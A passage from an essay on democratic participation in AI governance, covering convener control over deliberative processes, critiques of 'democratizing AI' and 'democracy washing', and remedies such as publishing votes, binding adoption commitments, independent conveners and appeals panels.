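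The table lists the main decisions that conveners and their staff keep for themselves.

| Decision | Can outsiders inspect it? | Can participants contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Usually | They can object, but rarely change it |
| Opening statements and moderation | Only if the convener also publishes rejected statements | They can add statements, which moderators may reject |
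| Choice of experts and briefing | Usually, but omissions are hard to notice | In some juries, by calling more witnesses |
| Prompts for AI interviewers, storytellers and mediators | Only if the convener publishes them | They can correct a text, but not the prompt behind it |
| Definition of "wiser" | Yes | Only by answering "no" or "not sure" |
| Adoption of the result | Only if the convener explains each decision | Rarely |

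Neither participants nor outsiders can normally reverse any of these decisions. In Snohomish County, residents can at least vote against councilmembers who ignore the assembly. Users who dislike a chatbot's rules can switch to a competitor, but the company may never learn which rule made them leave.

Defining "wiser" is an unusual kind of agenda control, because the definition determines what participants' answers mean. A participant who thinks wisdom means obeying God can still judge the moral graph's stories, but she cannot propose her own definition, and the software records her answers as if she had accepted the researchers' definition.

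### The case against consulting the public

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation doesn't answer a genuine demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it leads to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices its supporters want to correct. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

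The resource objection is serious because someone with two jobs can't easily give up three weekends, even for pay. The duplication objection is less convincing for the girl's question, because existing institutions rarely consider how a chatbot should discuss faith with a pregnant teenager. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, also points out that Himmelreich examines only one form of democratization, broad and direct public participation. A jury of 18 people is not broad participation, and a regulator with its own citizens' council would fit Himmelreich's alternative fairly well. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratization may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it because of arguments that seem plausible only at first.

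Other critics want the public to have power and complain that companies offer only the appearance of it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which favours democratic processes, argues that they bring companies legitimacy and cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact, an antitrust reorganization or the loss of public trust. These benefits are a reason to run a genuine process, but a company might hope to get them from one that gives the public no power.

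*Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* says that an OpenAI program on public input looks like "market research masquerading as a public good", because participants only advised and the company kept the power to decide. Lin calls the wider danger "democracy washing", where a vague label discourages people from examining what a project does.

Governments have the same problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied official consultations on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, more than half of them from academics. Officials did little to publicize the consultations and did not appear responsive to the comments.

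Aaronson and Moreno use a five-level scale of participation: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At the top level, organizers promise to implement whatever the public decides. None of the AI companies' projects described so far made that promise. OpenAI's study and Meta's forums seem to fit "consult", where organizers ask for feedback but make the decision themselves.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, distinguishes transparency from authorization. Publishing Claude's constitution showed people Anthropic's intentions but did not make the company answerable to them. Abiri thinks a thorough document can discourage public debate by making open questions look settled. He also notes that the constitution doesn't cover every model. Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it.

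Abiri is frustrated that the principles from Anthropic's 2023 experiment overlapped with the company's own by only about half, and that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. Ignoring the results without explanation is hard to defend. But adopting them wouldn't have provided public authorization either, because the project's staff made so many of the choices themselves.

Abiri therefore wants public institutions to have the authority, perhaps with citizens drafting the principles and public bodies interpreting them in particular cases. This would give the rules a democratic basis that no company can supply. But a government that could decide what chatbots say about abortion might change the advice after every election.

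### Remedies

Developers could give up some of their discretion without waiting for new institutions. The easiest step is to publish the votes, briefings, prompts and rejected statements, along with the rule for choosing winners, which they should announce in advance. Outsiders could then check whether a different cut-off would have changed the result, or whether moderators had screened out a particular point of view. When people talk about their own abortions, however, details can identify them even without a name. A developer could publish only the values cards from those conversations and let approved researchers read the transcripts.

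Publication doesn't oblige anyone to act, so a developer should also commit, before the process begins, to how it will respond to recommendations. A weak commitment would be to say within 90 days whether it accepts each recommendation and why. Participants should then have a chance to reply, which those in OpenAI's study did not get.

Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* includes decision-making power in its account of public participation. A company could give the public some of this power by promising to adopt any rule on a particular subject that 80% of a panel supports, unless the rule is illegal or breaches safety limits the company published beforehand. A company that won't make such a promise on any subject should call its process a consultation.

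An independent convener would take control of the agenda away from the company whose product is under discussion. It could ask a religious organization and an abortion-rights group to help write the question about the girl, and let each nominate witnesses. But formal independence isn't enough if the company can end the contract after an unwelcome result. Several companies could instead pay into a fund for a fixed number of years, with no say over which questions the convener asks. The convener would have its own biases, so the panel should also be able to add options and call witnesses.

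Even a well-run process will make mistakes that appear only when people use the model. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that people need ways to challenge decisions collectively, to guard against erroneous, exclusionary and arbitrary ones. Suppose a panel decides that a chatbot should suggest a pastor to religious girls, and Muslim users show that it suggests pastors to them too. A second panel, with none of the same members, could hear from these users and the developer, then suspend the rule until the next full consultation. It might require several separate complaints first, so that one organized campaign couldn't overturn every rule it disliked.

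Elected politicians could provide another check. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a reply to Lafont, suggests pairing a legislative chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public can scrutinize a proposal before it becomes law. A developer could similarly publish a panel's proposed rules weeks before training a model on them and invite regulators and the public to object.

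A developer that sets up an appeals panel could abolish it after losing a case, or let it lapse, as NICE did with its Citizens Council. The panel's budget and powers should be set in a contract or law that the developer can't change on its own.
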